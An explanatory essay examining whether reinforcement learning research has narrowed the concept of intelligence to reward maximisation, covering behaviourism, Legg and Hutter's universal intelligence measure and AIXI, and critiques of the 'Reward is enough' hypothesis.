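# Has reinforcement learning research narrowed the concept of intelligence to reward optimisation?

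## What do reward, intelligence and narrowing mean here?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. It became famous in the 2010s, when programs trained this way beat the best human players at the board game Go. In 2021 four prominent RL researchers proposed that all intelligence, in animals and machines, serves to maximise reward. Critics replied that the field had mistaken one useful formalism for the whole subject of intelligence. The dispute is partly mathematical, partly biological and partly about researchers' habits, and the participants do not always make clear which part they are arguing about.

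### The reinforcement learning loop

An RL problem consists of an agent, the system that chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. A robot's own body counts as part of the environment. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number that scores how well it is doing at that moment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and learning means improving that policy.

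Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the loop with a guessing game. A player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the machinery that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment, the guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, since that result comes up half the time and each of the others only a quarter. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and a player who keeps count will notice and switch to guessing two. The player can learn of the bias from the observations and rewards, without being told.

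What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total of its rewards over time, and not merely the next reward. Most RL work discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose a robot can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 points, so the robot should wait. At γ = 0.5 it is worth only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points, so the robot should take the 1 point now. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.58. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

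Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on for ever. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) interprets γ as though the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.5, our robot would have a one in four chance of still operating when the 3 points arrive.

Neither setting makes the robot cleverer. Whoever defines the problem chooses the discount rate, and that choice can determine which of two agents looks better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first has earned about 90 and the second about 36. After 1,000, the totals are about 900 and 936. Measuring intelligence by reward is therefore meaningful only if the measure specifies how much future reward counts.

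Deep RL kept the loop, the reward and the return, all decades old by then, but changed how agents store what they learn. When a problem has only a few possible states, an agent can keep a table with an entry for each. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to the lecture slides *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI* (Precup, 2022). No computer could store such a table, and a partly filled one would have no estimates for positions the agent had never visited. Deep RL replaces the table with a deep neural network, which estimates how promising a position is or proposes a move, and applies what it has learned from one position to similar ones. AlphaZero, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory to play Go, chess and shogi, learned from a reward of 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Success on that scale could make researchers far more confident in the reward-based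 view of intelligence without giving them any new argument that intelligence consists in maximising reward.

### Four claims that run together

The debate mixes at least four claims:

- (a) Intelligence is, by definition, the ability to maximise reward.
- (b) Maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence.
- (c) Every goal can be written as a reward.
- (d) Researchers have come to treat intelligence as reward maximisation because deep RL succeeded.

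Claim (a) is about the meaning of a word. Legg and Hutter come close to making it when they define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then express the goals as rewards. Claim (b) is a conjecture about what would happen in the world. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes this claim, and its standard example is a squirrel that needs perception, memory, planning and some skill at bluffing rivals to keep itself fed. Claim (c) is about what a notation can express. It is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, and theorists have since worked out the conditions under which it holds. Claim (d) is about recent history, and only evidence about researchers can settle it.

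It is easy to slide from one of these claims to another. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine (c) with a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". They point out that if intelligence is about achieving goals and every goal is a reward, then solving RL means building AI. The conclusion follows, but it needs both premises, and someone may accept (c) and reject McCarthy's definition. Silver and colleagues themselves warn in a footnote against confusing (b) with (c).

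In fact each of the four can be true while the other three are false.

In Legg and Hutter's version of (a), the ability has to extend over many environments. They remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. So a system could be superb at maximising one reward and still fail the definition. If pursuing a reward usually produced such systems, (b) would be false. Claim (c) could also be false, because a person who cannot rank justice against mercy, and is not indifferent between them, has aims that no single number represents. And (d) would be false if people accepted the definition on older grounds, as Legg and Hutter did in 2007, before deep RL's successes.

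(b) could be true without (a), just as boiling is enough to sterilise water even though "sterile" does not mean "boiled". Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", without mentioning reward. Someone who prefers that definition to (a) might still expect a reward-seeking agent to become adaptable in a rich enough world. Moreover, (b) requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, not that every goal be a reward. The reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), *Scalar reward is not enough*, contests the assumption that reward can be a single number. It therefore weakens (b) only to the extent that intelligence requires goals that a single number leaves out. (b) could also be true even if most researchers were not persuaded of it, in which case (d) would be false.

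Claim (c) is comparatively weak. The goal of proving a hard theorem can be written as a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, but an agent that tries strings of symbols at random may never receive the 1. If all rewards were that unhelpful, (c) could be true and (b) false, because writing a goal as a reward does not guarantee that an agent can learn to reach it. Claim (a) would be false if intelligence included something besides reaching goals, such as understanding, and (d) would be false if researchers had never stopped thinking that it did.

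Finally, (d) does not depend on any of the others, since a field can adopt a wrong idea on the strength of impressive results. Conversely, if researchers took up the reward view because of a run of victories at board games, that would show that they had a poor reason for holding it, not that the view is wrong. Much criticism of the field mistakenly treats an unflattering history of an idea as a refutation.

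### Why a narrower term is not yet a mistake

Some researchers may use "intelligence" to mean the ability to maximise reward, which would leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by the word. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the purpose of the new definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for scientific or philosophical use.

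Carnap's stock example is fish. As Brun (2015) retells it in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the everyday concept serves fishmongers well but biologists badly. It once included whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept Carnap calls *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. They chose the new grouping because they could state more general truths about it, not because fishmongers had misused the word.

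Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though he allowed "considerable differences". It should be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning useful in stating many laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. These criteria can conflict. Defining intelligence as speed at solving a thousand equations would be exact and simple, but the result would hardly be recognisable as intelligence. An exact concept can also be unfruitful. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by a precise test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

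This method doesn't require a single correct replacement for a concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, different explications of one concept can coexist for different purposes. Carnap himself split "probability" into two concepts, one for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and another for how often something happens in the long run. "Intelligence" may need to be split in a similar way.

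Reward maximisation does well on exactness, given the definitions above, and on simplicity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions and finds this one among the simplest but seriously deficient in similarity and fruitfulness. Chen is mistaken in objecting that the definition overrates greedy agents, which take what they can at every stage when people usually think it smarter to wait for more. At γ = 0.9, the robot maximises its return by waiting for its 3 points, so taking the single point would be a failure. Another of Chen's objections is harder to answer. A program may pursue only a game's score, while a human player gives up points for enjoyment, so comparing their scores does not show which is better at achieving its goals.

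Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's whole method, arguing that replacing a concept does not solve the original problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once somebody states them precisely. For intelligence, much depends on whether researchers keep studying what the narrower term excludes. Zoologists went on studying whales as mammals after they stopped classifying them as fish. If researchers exclude, say, understanding or curiosity from "intelligence" but study them under other names, the narrower term does little harm, but it is worrying if nobody studies them any more.

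### What evidence of narrowing would look like

Narrowing here means that researchers, over time, stop studying whatever does not fit reward maximisation or stop counting it as intelligence. Claim (d) is that this has happened and that deep RL caused it.

Showing that the concept has narrowed would require comparing like with like from before and after deep RL's rise, using textbook definitions, surveys of researchers, or the topics of conference papers. A count of RL papers would not be enough, because an engineer who uses reward to train a walking robot need not hold any view about intelligence. Testimony from inside the field carries some weight. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), two of them at Google DeepMind, list the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have "conditioned" modern RL, along with the habit of treating learning as finding the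 solution to a task rather than as adaptation. But they are describing RL, which is only a part of AI, and these dogmas may be as old as RL itself, in which case they would not be evidence of a change.

The cause is harder to establish because neural networks, computing power and commercial money all grew over the same years, and any of them might have changed what researchers work on. Some critics also trace the reward view to ideas far older than deep RL. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces it to the self-interested "economic man" of political economy and finds that it overlaps heavily with radical behaviourism. Deep RL may still have revived an old idea. The best evidence of that would be researchers who changed their definitions after deep RL's successes and cited those successes as a reason. The commentary by Crosby and Shevlin (2020) on Wang's definition comes close. They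 suggest giving task success a slightly larger role, partly because this would bring the associated research closer to deep RL. However, this is a single commentary, and deep RL is only one of their two reasons. The other is that the change fits how people speak of intelligence in animals and human experts.

Finally, (d) requires that alternative lines of work shrank, went unfunded or dropped out of the textbooks because they did not fit. Wang holds that a definition influences the path of research, which makes such losses plausible but does not show that they occurred. A topic's share of papers can also mislead, because in a growing field it may fall from a tenth to a twentieth while the number of people working on the topic doubles. Labels can mislead too. Murphy's overview of RL has sections on imitation, on learning models of the world, and on "intrinsic motivation for reward-free RL",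 in which agents explore without any reward from outside. Classifying all of this as reward maximisation because it is labelled RL would make the subject seem to have narrowed when it had in fact broadened.

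## Was intelligence tied to goals and reward before deep reinforcement learning?

If researchers already equated intelligence with maximising reward before deep RL existed, deep RL cannot have given them the idea. Deep RL is usually dated to 2013, when DeepMind trained a neural network to play Atari video games from screen images and the score. By then psychologists had been explaining learning in terms of reward for about a hundred years, and economists had been describing rational choice as the maximisation of a single number since the 1940s. AI researchers drew on both traditions, but neither provided a definition of intelligence without further work.

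### Behaviourism and its critics

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and timed how long they took to get out. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he stated the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brings it satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brings discomfort. The greater the satisfaction, the stronger the bond between situation and response (Appalachian State University, *Thorndike's Law of Effect*). Thorndike thought that this law and another, about the effect of repetition alone, explained all learning, and he promised to show that "no additional forces are needed" (Classics in the History of Psychology).

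Thorndike's concept of intelligence was narrow too. According to the Classics in the History of Psychology introduction to the book, he saw animal intelligence solely as the ability to form new associations, and supposed that even human reason arose from an increase in their number. But this is not yet reward maximisation, because Thorndike's cat has no goal. It presses the lever out of a habit formed by past satisfactions, not because it expects to get out.

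Thorndike's law influenced later behaviourists, including B. F. Skinner, who replaced "satisfaction" with "reinforcement", meaning any consequence that makes a response more frequent. Skinner's radical behaviourism treated thoughts and feelings as behaviour to explain, not as causes of what people do. He extended this account to language in his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and argued that Skinner's terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the remark to some subtle property of the painting. But the person could also have said that it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, and then Skinner would have had to pick a different property. Since he could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, he could not use it to predict the response.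 Chomsky had the same complaint about reinforcement. If writers can be "reinforced" by imagining readers they will never meet, the word means little more than that they wanted to write. He also noted that children produce and understand sentences they have never heard, although nobody rewards them for each correct one, and he concluded that they must bring a good deal of structure to the task themselves.

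Chomsky's complaint about reinforcement does not apply to a typical RL problem, where the designer fixes the reward before the agent acts. It does apply when someone watches an animal or a person and then attributes to them whatever reward would explain what they did. His argument about children is a problem only for the view that reward alone explains learning, and an RL agent can start with as much built-in structure as its designer likes.

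### What RL kept from behaviourism

Glukhov's charge that reward maximisation overlaps with radical behaviourism is therefore about half right. Legg and Hutter describe a series of simple agents that shows the differences. The most basic one keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This is close to what Thorndike's cat does, except that even this agent predicts a reward, which the cat doesn't.

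Suppose the basic agent is in a world that rewards it only when its action differs from its previous one. It cannot learn to alternate, because its table does not record its previous action. An agent that also remembers its last two actions, observations and rewards does learn to alternate.

Memory alone is not enough for an agent to choose well in an environment modelled on a playground slide. The agent earns a small reward for each step it rests at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a large reward for sliding down on the next step. All the rewards halve from one step to the next. Over the first two steps, resting twice earns 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless a random move sends it up. To choose the slide deliberately, it has to add its estimates of the next two rewards, which is a simple form of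 planning. RL researchers build memory, models of the world and planning into their agents and treat them as causes of the agents' behaviour, whereas Skinner denied that thoughts cause behaviour.

RL kept reward as a way of telling a learner what to do. Legg and Hutter openly take this idea from animal research. A psychologist cannot explain a task to a rat and so gives it food for the right behaviour. A machine may not understand language either, they reason, so a test of machine intelligence should also use rewards. One drawback they acknowledge, familiar from animal research, is that a low score may mean either that the learner could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

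They also share the behaviourists' interest in outward performance. Their reply to critics who ask about understanding or consciousness is that these matter only if they measurably affect how well the agent does. By this standard, a gigantic look-up table that performed well everywhere would count as intelligent. Abel and colleagues object to something similar in RL, which they call an "environment spotlight", a tendency to model environments rather than agents.

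### Rational agents

The single number came from economics, where in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions choose as if they were maximising the average of one quantity, called utility. To adapt an example from Bowling and colleagues, suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, and finds a banana as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate. If we set the apple's utility at 1 and the chocolate's at 0, the banana's must be 0.7. Repeating the exercise gives a number for every outcome.

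This is a theory of consistency, and a person can be perfectly consistent about fruit without being very intelligent. It also assigns numbers to whole outcomes, whereas an RL agent receives rewards step by step. Converting those numbers into stepwise rewards requires a further condition.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig taught the idea to AI students in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They organised the subject around the rational agent, which picks the action it expects to maximise a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. A performance measure is much like a return because it scores the agent's behaviour from outside. But Russell and Norvig presented rational action as only one of four ways to think about AI, alongside acting like a human, thinking like a human and thinking logically. Most of the book was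 about search, logic, planning and probability, and RL had a single chapter. Students in the 1990s could therefore learn that AI was about maximising something without learning that it should be done by trial and error with rewards.

### From goals to rewards

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, without mentioning utility or reward. Bowling and colleagues cite a 1998 version of the definition. The word "computational" presumably excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people achieve goals.

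It is odd that McCarthy's definition became a premise in an argument for RL, because he had no special interest in RL. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a question-and-answer article for lay readers, lists a dozen branches of AI, from logic and planning to genetic programming. The list includes "learning from experience" but not RL. In the approach McCarthy favoured, a program's goals are sentences in a logical language, and the program infers which actions would achieve them. He also did not think that success at a task proved much about a program's intelligence. He complains that chess programs play at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and compares the contests between them to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

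The other premise is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates to 2004. The conclusion is that solving RL is sufficient for building AI. Bowling and colleagues add in a footnote that it may also be necessary, since any system able to achieve every goal would be maximising reward at least implicitly.

The argument proves less than it seems to. To "solve RL" here means to build an agent that does well on any reward in any environment, which is as big a problem as the one it replaces. The argument also gives no reason to prefer the methods that RL researchers actually use, since a machine that reached every goal by McCarthy's logical inference would have solved RL too. Someone also has to turn the goal into a reward. When an engineer spends weeks designing a reward that captures what the customer wants, the engineer has done some of the computation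 that achieves the customer's goal.

Sutton does not seem to have changed his concept of intelligence after deep RL's successes. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 post in which Sutton began from McCarthy's definition and asked what it means to have a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. In a 2021 discussion published by AIhub, another speaker suggested that on Sutton's view an agent maximising reward in a general enough setting would become generally intelligent. Sutton called this "not unfair", but said that intelligence was something simpler and gave McCarthy's definition again. However, he had worked on RL since the 1980s, before deep RL, so he was less likely than most to change his view because of it.

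### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the link between goals and rewards into an equation in 2007. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent at all, from a fly to a computer program. Their informal definition leaves open which environments count and by how much. The equation settles both:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they need no discount rate. Each environment determines when rewards arrive, and any preference for early reward is built into that timing. They also require that a computer could in principle simulate each environment, including its probabilities.

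K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but we would not think someone clever for answering 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average if simple environments count for more.

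The toy example below shows how the sum works with three environments. The specialist is perfect in environment A and useless in the other two, while the generalist is fairly good in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

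The generalist scores slightly higher. Legg and Hutter's actual measure covers infinitely many environments, and a specialist usually does much worse on it. Chess takes many bits to describe, so playing it adds very little to Deep Blue's score, and everything else adds almost nothing. By this measure, Deep Blue is less intelligent than the basic agent with the table.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, works out all the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter present universal intelligence as a distillation of what psychologists and others mean by intelligence, but they also say that they derived it from a ranking of agents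 that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The perfect reward maximiser's top score is therefore hardly independent support for their definition.

The more serious problem is with K, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose that on a different machine environment B takes 3 bits instead of 2. Its weight falls to 1/8 and the generalist's total drops to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the specialist now scores higher, with 0.5, even though neither agent has changed.

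Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents ranked, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. However, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes the result that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment one chooses.

Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. In one of their examples, an agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward forever or none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, any agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. Using a related construction, they prove that for every computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine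 gives it very close to the maximum score. Conversely, an AIXI agent built around one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

Pure prediction avoids this problem because the predictor sees the right answer after each guess, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does. If it starts out assuming that some action leads to disaster, it may never try the action and so never find out whether the assumption is true. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper on comparing agents, raises a separate worry about bias towards simple environments, since almost all environments have a complexity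 above 100 bits and each of those has a vanishingly small weight.

This undermines the hope of deciding mathematically which goals matter, though it doesn't refute the informal definition. Legg and Hutter had criticised IQ tests because their designers choose the mix of puzzles, but whoever picks the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's own measure makes much the same choice.

### Seventy other definitions

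A survey by the same two researchers gives the best evidence of how typical the goal-based view was at the time. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote of the capacity to inhibit an instinctive adjustment, R. W. Young of perceiving order in what had seemed disordered, and the AI researcher Roger Schank of "getting better over time".

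The word "goal" appears in none of the 18 collective definitions, 2 of the 35 by psychologists, and 9 of the 18 by AI researchers. "Understand" or "understanding" appears in 10 of the collective definitions and none of the AI researchers'. No definition in any group mentions reward. Word counts are crude, and some of the psychologists express a similar idea in other words, such as having "an end in view". Legg and Hutter also gathered whatever definitions they came across, and one of the nine that use "goal" is their own. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that AI researchers already had an unusually goal-centred concept of intelligence six years before the Atari result.

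Legg and Hutter see more agreement in the list than this. They argue that their definition implicitly includes learning, adapting and understanding, since an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. Their longer paper starts from ten psychologists' definitions that they consider similar in outlook. Only Robert Sternberg's mentions goals. They infer goals in the others from the idea that an intelligent individual succeeds or profits, which implies something to succeed at. The inference is fair, but it makes understanding count only so far as it helps an agent achieve its goals, a condition that is absent when a dictionary simply lists understanding as part of intelligence.

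### What was left for deep RL to change

The link between intelligence and goals is therefore older than deep RL, and so is the link between goals and reward, though fewer people accepted the second. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported that the most common criticism of their equation at conferences was that it was obviously wrong. The second most common was that it was obviously right and already known, because they had done little more than describe RL. They also remarked that not everybody accepted RL as the most general framework for AI.

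The definition of intelligence by reward may even have influenced deep RL. Legg, who had helped define intelligence this way, co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory that made deep RL famous, in 2010. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test two years before the Atari result.

Before 2013 there was much less reason to believe that pursuing reward would produce anything very intelligent in practice. AIXI could not be run, and RL's best-known success was a program that played backgammon. Deep RL could have changed that belief and spread an existing definition to people who had ignored it. But some researchers broadened their definitions during the years when deep RL was supposedly narrowing them. The 2007 collection includes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex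 environments". In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect of intelligence among several, including joy, growth and choice, and denies that any single number can measure the whole. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one facet of a broader concept, the ability to generate new examples of a kind from given ones. Two cases cannot show which way the field as a whole went.

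## What does the "reward is enough" hypothesis claim, and does its argument hold?

By 2021 RL researchers had the impressive practical results that Legg and Hutter lacked in 2007. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward", that is, as ways for an agent to get more reward.

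Silver and colleagues were arguing against giving each ability a problem of its own. Researchers had treated perception as labelling objects, language as parsing sentences, and social intelligence as finding equilibria in games. This produced good specialised programs but left open how to combine them. They also think it doesn't explain well why anything would have these abilities. A program that can tell crocodiles from logs shows what the ability is, but not that an animal needs it to avoid being eaten.

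### The argument

Their case has four steps:

1. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, an agent needs many different abilities to succeed.
2. Whatever maximises reward there must therefore have those abilities.
3. So one simple reward can be enough to produce them all.
4. An agent that learns by trial and error could, in practice, become good enough at maximising reward to acquire them.

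Suppose a squirrel's only reward is being less hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead rivals that might steal them. The reward doesn't specify any of these abilities. The complexity comes from the squirrel's surroundings and its own body. Nuts vary in shape, leaves and snow cover them, and the squirrel gets old or injured. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would similarly need to recognise dirty dishes, follow conversations well enough to predict messes, and persuade young children to make fewer of them.

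Silver and colleagues also pick a deliberately silly reward, +1 for every round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent would have to find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles and recruit helpers. Eventually it might quarry and shape new pebbles or found a pebble-collecting company. If maximising even this reward requires engineering and management, designers don't need to search for a special reward that brings out intelligence. Similarly, the squirrel would need much the same abilities if its reward were avoiding pain or having offspring.

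The conjecture about learning is separate from the claim that a reward maximiser must be intelligent, which would apply equally to an agent that evolution or an engineer had fully equipped in advance. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything about lions, and "Reward is enough" accepts that this knowledge must be innate. Learning matters because the world contains more useful knowledge than any agent can start with. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while someone born in Africa needs to know about savannah and lions. But "Reward is enough" does not guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and it concedes that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

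### Social intelligence and language

Social intelligence is one ability that looks hard to get from a single reward. Game theorists usually study it by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Silver and colleagues instead take the viewpoint of one agent and treat all other agents as part of its environment.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter each. A reward maximiser would play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter. If the opponent notices and adapts, the maximiser has to become less predictable. Reward could therefore lead an agent to anticipate others, bluff and hide information.

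The hypothesis explains well how an agent deals with opponents. Glukhov objects that it cannot explain why societies have rules, norms and customs, because breaking a rule often benefits the person who does it. It can explain some of them, since people who expect to meet again have reasons to keep their word and to punish cheats. But these explanations involve a whole population and its history, whereas Silver and colleagues start with one agent in a world where the others already exist.

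The account of language in "Reward is enough" has the same gap. On this account, an agent that understands a shout of "danger" can avoid harm, one that can say "fetch" can get a dog to bring things, and one that can negotiate may get more food. Language is therefore a complicated way of acting on others, and an agent that lives among speakers would gain by learning it. But this doesn't explain how language arose, because the agent's environment already contains a language that people took a very long time to develop.

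Glukhov raises a different objection, that literature and philosophy don't reliably reward their authors and can do them serious harm. I don't think this counts against the hypothesis, which is about abilities, not every use people make of them. If people acquired language because it helped them get food and allies, they could still use it to write poems that leave them worse off.

### Is the argument circular or trivial?

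The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the argument "entirely circular". He finds three propositions in it: maximising reward produces intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them. Together they seem to imply that the ability to maximise reward comes from maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the explanation a student gives in Molière's play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

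The paper makes claim (b), because its hypothesis concerns abilities that we can recognise without mentioning reward. Whether a pebble collector can read a map or follow a conversation is a question of fact, and the answer could be no. The charge would succeed if the paper instead made claim (a), that intelligence is by definition the ability to maximise reward. The background section comes close to this when it quotes McCarthy's definition and presents RL as the formal version of goal-seeking intelligence.

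The goal-based definition still has some influence on the argument. Silver and colleagues reject rival principles, such as prediction or minimising surprise, on the grounds that they don't tell an agent how to act or don't serve a wide enough range of goals. These are good reasons only for someone who already thinks of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

Roitblat's criticism is stronger when it addresses how the paper argues that reward maximisation produces particular abilities. "Reward is enough" repeatedly argues that if an environment demands an ability, a reward maximiser will have it. If "demands" means that no agent could do as well without the ability, this is true but uninformative. Whether the natural world demands an ability such as language is a more interesting question, but the paper mostly answers it with plausible stories.

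Roitblat borrows a warning about such stories from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who complained that their colleagues invented a purpose for every trait. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of building with arches, though they may look as if the architect planned them for their decoration. Some abilities may be by-products too. That would contradict the claim that every ability serves reward, but not the claim that pursuing reward is enough to produce them, because the pursuit could still produce abilities as by-products.

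Another worry is that the hypothesis is trivially true, because someone can write a reward that any given behaviour maximises. An agent that prints the digit 7 forever is optimal if each 7 earns a point. Silver and colleagues reply that their claim is "much stronger", because they expect abilities to arise from rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. An agent that learned to recognise objects would support the hypothesis if it had been rewarded for collecting pebbles, but not if it had been rewarded for labelling objects correctly.

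This is a good answer if applied consistently, but "Reward is enough" also allows rewards that come from people, including feedback on "I'll know it when I see it" goals. If someone gives a thumbs-up whenever an agent says something intelligent, that person is choosing the reward to elicit intelligence, and the claim becomes trivial again.

The paper by Silver and colleagues also never specifies how rich an environment has to be. In a 2025 course at McGill University, slides on the paper described most environments in RL research as "definitely NOT rich enough". If so, an agent's failure to become intelligent in one of them is not evidence against the hypothesis, and it is hard to see what experiment could provide such evidence.

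### Economic man

Glukhov's objection that the hypothesis imports an economic model of human beings leads back to the objection that it is trivial. Glukhov argues that people plainly don't calculate how to become as rich as possible, as that model assumes. People keep innovating even though the typical innovator can expect to gain little or even to lose by it, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Typical criminals would have earned more over their lives in legal work.

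These are objections to the theory that people maximise wealth. The squirrel in *Reward is enough* maximises satiation and the pebble collector maximises pebbles, so the hypothesis is not specifically about money, or even selfishness. An agent rewarded for other people's health could also maximise reward.

One could add a sense of calling or fulfilment to the entrepreneurs' reward. Glukhov replies that we could then no longer identify what they are maximising, or explain how they would know they were maximising it. Like Chomsky's complaint about reinforcement, this is an objection to explaining human behaviour by reward, but it does not apply to a pebble collector whose reward an engineer sets in advance. Glukhov also argues, as Vamplew and colleagues do at more length, that real agents have conflicting aims that a single number represents poorly.

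### Does success require intelligence?

The argument assumes that an agent needs many abilities to do well in a rich environment. Glukhov points out that the most successful organisms by biomass are plants, with bacteria a distant second. Both live in the same natural world as we do and survive without planning or language.

If maximising reward only means doing well, squirrels fit the hypothesis, but grass is a counterexample. One could reply that plants do well without maximising anything. An organism that left as many descendants as physically possible might have to be very clever, perhaps enough to farm other planets. But no animal maximises in that sense either, so squirrels and people would no longer be examples of what reward maximisation produces.

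Silver and colleagues could answer that a squirrel can't live by photosynthesis, and that an animal with its teeth and stomach does need memory and planning to succeed. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the squirrel's body and evolutionary history part of the explanation, along with reward and environment.

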